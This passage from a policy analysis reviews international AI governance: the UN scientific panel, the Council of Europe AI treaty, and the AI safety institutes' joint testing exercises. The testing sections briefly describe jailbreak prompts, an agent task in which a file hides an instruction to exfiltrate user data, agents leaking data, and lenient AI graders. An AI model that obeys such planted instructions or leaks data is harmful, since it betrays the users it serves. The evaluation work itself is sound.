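They said none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They proposed that it publish its method, open up its deliberations, show where members disagree and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They also wanted governments to pool their donations and the UN to separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which is in a UN office with its own policy aims. Dignum had been a member of the UN Advisory Body, so she was not an opponent of the idea of a panel.

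The missing rules are the most serious problem. The UK had asked for them in February, and without them a reader can't tell whether a topic is prominent because of the evidence or because of who took part. The preliminary report was written in six weeks, which may explain the gap, but that will not excuse the same gap in the full report in 2027.

The panel does not appear to have answered the five proposals publicly, but its report describes some protections. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the drafting staff answer to the panel on content. Ressa had told reporters that the text was "the minimum we all agree on" and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. Her account helps explain why readers see so little disagreement, but not how members resolved it.

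Conflicts of interest became an issue again in September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after an investigation into the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. If each member fully declared their interests, outsiders could judge how much such links matter.

The Safety Report would not pass all of these tests either. British officials help to run its secretariat, and companies review its drafts even though it discusses their models.

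### Did the plan for two reports work?

Pouget and colleagues made a detailed case for two reports before the UN panel existed. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, after a workshop in July 2024, they argued that no single process could do everything governments wanted. If many governments help to write a report, they are more likely to accept its findings, but the work is slower and political bargaining can weaken the text. A small group of scientists can work faster and in more depth, but governments may ignore the result.

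One proposed solution was to have two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a separate yearly report on advanced AI, with a permanent host outside the UN.

The UN instead chose independent scientists and a yearly report, so both reports now rely on the same basic method. That weakens the case for having two, because they differ mainly in scope and membership. The UN also gave up the main benefit of the IPCC model, which is that governments find it hard to reject findings after they have approved a summary of them. No government has approved anything in the UN panel's report.

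Pouget and colleagues also feared that a report led by scientists at the UN might pay too little attention to the risks of advanced AI. So far the opposite complaint has come up. Tucker and colleagues thought that the preliminary report emphasized advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the harm and inequality that existing systems cause in much less depth. They noted that this focus matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

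The Carnegie paper was right that the two bodies need to coordinate. It suggested joint events, shared experts and a written agreement between them. So far, coordination has happened mostly through people. The UN nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, and Bengio leads one project and co-leads the other. This makes it easier to avoid duplication, but it also makes agreement between the two reports less convincing, because a sceptical government can put it down to shared leadership. The link could also disappear if Bengio left either post. A short written agreement on topics and timing would be more durable.

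### New York in May, Geneva in June

Companies, researchers and civil society groups joined governments at the first session of the UN Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The discussions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety and human rights. According to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN meetings, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities.

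The Dialogue produces a summary written by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated declaration, and the summary feeds into other UN work. In 2026 the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Tanner and colleagues reported that experts who discussed the session at a Brookings Institution forum later that month were broadly positive. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

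The second session, in New York in May 2027, will coincide with a UN review of the Global Digital Compact. The next AI summit follows in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Many of the same officials will presumably have to prepare for both, but the meetings work differently:

| | UN Global Dialogue | Geneva AI summit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can come | Every UN member state, by right | Whoever Switzerland invites |
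| Who sets the agenda | The General Assembly's resolution lists the themes, and the co-chairs organise them | Mostly Switzerland, as host |
| Usual result | A summary by the co-chairs | A declaration that governments endorse, and often company promises |
| Scientific report | The UN panel must present its yearly report | The Safety Report has come out before recent summits, but no rule requires it |
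| What happens next | The UN has no mandate to hold a session after New York | A host is already in place for 2028 |

Because the summit comes second, Switzerland could use it to follow up on New York. The New York dialogue ends in a summary, which can identify a problem that many countries share. Switzerland could then use the summit to ask willing governments and companies for specific promises. It is well placed to do this because it also helps convene the UN telecommunication agency's yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva.

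The consultations before the first Dialogue ran for six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. They showed how hard it will be to agree on priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Capacity-building and safety are closer aims than the ranking suggests. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government without that expertise can sign a safety agreement but can't check whether anyone keeps it. Training its officials to test AI systems would count as capacity-building and also improve safety. Much of what governments ask for, such as cheaper computing power, would build capacity without improving safety, so the disagreement over money and attention will remain.

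### One central body or a network?

Supporters of a central UN role argue that every country has a seat at the UN, and that a small government cannot send experts to a dozen separate forums. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the existing venues, including the summits, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and described a permanent UN platform as a promising addition.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the first two Dialogues produce six results, including a global framework for evaluating the most advanced AI, a way to make national rules work together, and a paper on how the various institutions should relate to each other. These would require much more than a co-chairs' summary, and the Dialogue has only one session left to deliver them.

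The argument for a network of forums is that they have different strengths and some can continue if others fail. The Safety Report continued after the US withdrew its support. The US voted against the UN panel, then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration the same month. If the UN had been the only forum, the US, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would have been outside the effort. The drawbacks of a network are that forums repeat each other's work and poorer countries struggle to follow them all. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would not solve this, because its founding signatories include no Western countries and few African ones.

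For now the network is the more realistic choice, with the UN as the place where every country can hear what the other forums are doing. One participant at the Brookings forum compared this role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. This arrangement would need no new treaty, but the General Assembly would have to extend the Dialogue beyond 2027. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, so without an extension the panel will keep writing yearly reports after the meeting meant to discuss them has ended.

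## Who writes binding law, and who tests the models?

Scientific reports can describe a risk, but it takes law to make anyone reduce it and testing to find out whether a particular new model poses it. The AI summits have provided neither, because their declarations aren't binding and ministers can't examine a model in a two-day meeting. The Council of Europe wrote the first international treaty on AI, and governments' AI institutes test the models. The summits had little to do with the treaty, since negotiations were already under way when the Bletchley summit met, but they did a lot to bring the institutes together.

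### What the treaty requires

Negotiating the Framework Convention took about two years. According to the Council of Europe (2025), its 46 member states and the EU negotiated the text with 11 other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the US and Uruguay. China and India did not take part. The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature that September.

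Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published, each state that joins must have laws or other measures to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations;
- stop people from using AI to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions;
- ensure transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content;
- hold someone accountable when AI harms people's rights.

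Other chapters cover remedies for victims and risk management. The measures can be lighter where harm is less likely or less severe, and each state fits them into its own legal system. The treaty therefore sets goals for governments and leaves them to write the rules that a company or public office would follow.

The treaty's subject is also much wider than the early summits' concern with severe risks from the most capable models. It covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, however simple. For example, it applies to a welfare office that uses a basic scoring program to rank benefit claims. It mostly does not apply to a developer that checks whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon. This is because the treaty exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's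 rights. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, apply while a company is still developing a model.

### The choice over companies and the security exemption

A state that joins must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

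Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, trace this arrangement to a dispute among the negotiators. They cite media reports that the US, the UK, Japan and Israel wanted to exclude the private sector entirely. Writing from the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, they object that "other appropriate measures" is undefined, so a state could promise very little. The treaty's defenders would probably reply that a stricter text would have had fewer signatures and might have lost the US. But the US has not ratified the treaty, so the concession has gained little so far.

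Only three signatories have announced how they will apply the treaty to companies, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which already regulates AI in its member states. Ukraine will use other measures, which it did not specify.

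The treaty also does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. It excludes national defence completely. Babická and Giacomin call the security provision a blanket exemption and contrast it with the practice of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually asks whether a restriction on rights is necessary and proportionate. That court still has jurisdiction over the Council of Europe's members when they use AI, so people in those countries keep some protection. People affected by the security work of a non-European party, such as the US, could not bring a case to the court.

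### One ratification out of the five needed

The treaty enters into force just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified on 15 May. The treaty is therefore not in force, although some websites say it is. Even if four more signatories had ratified in early December, it could not have entered into force before April 2027.

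The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately, so the three missing European ratifications will most likely have to come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Norway, Switzerland and the UK. Albania, the latest of them, signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

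Five of the 11 non-European states that helped negotiate the treaty have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the US and Uruguay. Countries that did not help negotiate it can join after it enters into force, but only by invitation and with the consent of every party. China could sign the next summit's declaration much more easily.

The Paris summit didn't change the treaty's text, but it gave countries an occasion and an audience for signing it. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, just before an event on Africa's role in AI governance that the Council of Europe held as part of the summit. Any organisation whose treaty needs signatures can use a summit this way, with little extra work for the host. The US and the UK had signed the treaty five months earlier but declined to sign the summit's own voluntary statement. A new US president had taken office in between.

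### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The British and American governments announced their AI institutes the week of the Bletchley summit. In April 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum under which the institutes would develop shared testing methods, carry out at least one joint test and explore staff exchanges. The UK made similar agreements with Canada that May and with Singapore in November.

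These bilateral agreements led to some of the closest cooperation so far. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Other pairs have since worked together. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested how AI agents handle sensitive data in routine office tasks, and that the agents sometimes leaked data even when nobody was trying to trick them.

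The larger network came out of the Seoul summit, where leaders agreed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science and the US commerce secretary announced a network of institutes. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were not among the ten initial members when the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was a member, although it had not signed.

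In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. They might share results from their national tests "as appropriate", so each government can keep any result to itself. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, the Seoul agreement also let each government decide what "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI meant and what its institute should do.

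The members also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, presented the list in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* as building on the Bletchley and Seoul texts, the work of the OECD and the Hiroshima Process, and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list contained no test or risk threshold that an institute could apply to a model.

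### What the joint tests found

The Institute network published the results of three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Their main purpose was to find out how several governments could test a model in the same way.

| Exercise | Who led it | What they tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | One model on maths, reading and 14 languages | Small differences in method changed the scores |
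| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Two models on five kinds of harm in ten languages | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore and the UK | Two models on fraud and data leaks in nine languages; two on hacking tasks | Agents behaved less safely than models did in conversation |

The pilot shows why institutes need to compare their methods. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the three teams gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. Singapore first recorded a score of 89.9%, while the US recorded 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final results differently. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

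The gap was larger on a reading test, where the American team scored the model at 82.7 and the British team at 73.3. The scores differed because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions. Both were reasonable ways to run the test, but if a company had promised to stop at a score of 80, the two governments would have disagreed about whether it had to. The risk thresholds that companies promised in Seoul therefore need an agreed way of measuring as well as a number.

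For the second exercise, the institutes used 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that participants translated the prompts into nine other languages and gave them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

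Both models' safety scores in every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English scores, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then partly answered it anyway. A tester who speaks only English would miss such failures, so a network with members in several regions has an advantage. The figures are only indicative because the report relies on one run per language and few reviewers.

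The third exercise tested AI agents with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. In one type of task, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send away the user's private data. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better model passed about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other about 35%. The highest score in the earlier test of conversations was about 99%.

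That comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted an agent as failing if it either did something harmful or refused a harmless task. It also used different models and topics from the earlier exercise. A more useful finding for other testers is that the two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on AI graders alone would therefore tend to make agents look safer than they are.

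On the hacking tasks, the British, Australian and EU teams found that faults in the simulated computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so some of those failures may reflect a bad test instead of a weak model. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes how its AI Office ran part of the exercise. The same office helps to enforce the AI Act, so it can use what it learns about testing when it supervises companies. Most of the other institutes have no such legal powers.

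All three exercises used models that are now well behind the best available, so their scores help little in judging today's risks, though the methods will stay useful for longer. The network did not report a joint test of an unreleased model, which is the kind of test that could stop a dangerous release. For such tests, governments still depend on their own institutes and on companies that agree to give them access.

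### New names and a narrower purpose

In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. That June the US turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre still tests models for national security risks through voluntary agreements with companies. It also assesses foreign AI systems and has a mandate to resist foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

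Both institutes kept the part of their work most closely related to the severe risks discussed at Bletchley. The American change was larger, because an agency that protects its own country's companies from foreign rules is less likely to help other governments prepare such rules. The US co-led the pilot, but the full reports on the second and third exercises do not list it as a participant.

In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the change as part of a wider trend. The UK now coordinates the network, which the US first chaired. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* linked the new focus to public trust and the adoption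 of AI, whereas in 2024 the members had written about reducing harm.

The new name makes little difference to the joint tests, which were about measurement from the beginning, but it matters more for what outsiders can expect. A network for measurement can help governments measure a risk, but it leaves others to decide whether that risk is acceptable. If the network had kept its focus on AI safety, it might eventually have told governments which risks were too high.

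In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. It is for independent organisations that test AI (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, and handle records and software faults. Much of this matches problems the teams had met in their own exercises. The guidance also draws on a NIST document, so American methods still influence the network. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

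### Why a summit cannot do this, and what it costs

Small groups of institutes can share things that would be useless or dangerous to share at a summit. The three teams in the pilot met weekly for about two months and read each other's code. Dozens of delegations at a two-day summit could not do that, and few of them would have staff who could follow the discussion.

Secrecy is another reason. The Canadian institute has argued that testers should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards, which could help an attacker. Developers could also train a model on published questions, making its later scores meaningless. A government will share this material only with partners it trusts, and a company will be more willing to give access to an unreleased model if few people see the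 results.

The drawback is that China is outside the network, although it attends the summits and its companies make some of the most capable models that anyone can download. If Chinese and Western testers disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, they would have no regular way to compare their code, as the British, American and Singaporean teams did, and each side could dismiss the other's result as political.

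The need for secrecy only partly justifies this exclusion. It is a good reason to keep tests on weapons, or on unreleased models, within a small group. But the joint exercises relied mostly on public test questions and on models that anyone could download. Even the hacking strand used two public benchmarks. Chinese scientists could have taken part in most of this work without seeing anything secret, so distrust between governments better explains their absence. Members might still have been less frank with each other if a rival had attended the same meetings.

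There are partial ways around the problem. The network's institutes can test downloadable Chinese models without permission from the developer or the Chinese government, and Chinese testers can use the network's published guidance and its members' open-source tools. Scientists from governments outside the network also attended the San Francisco launch, so a government need not be a member for its scientists to join a discussion. The network could invite Chinese testers to repeat a public exercise, such as the one on languages, and compare results to see whether both sides can agree on a score. Members could still keep sensitive tests to themselves.
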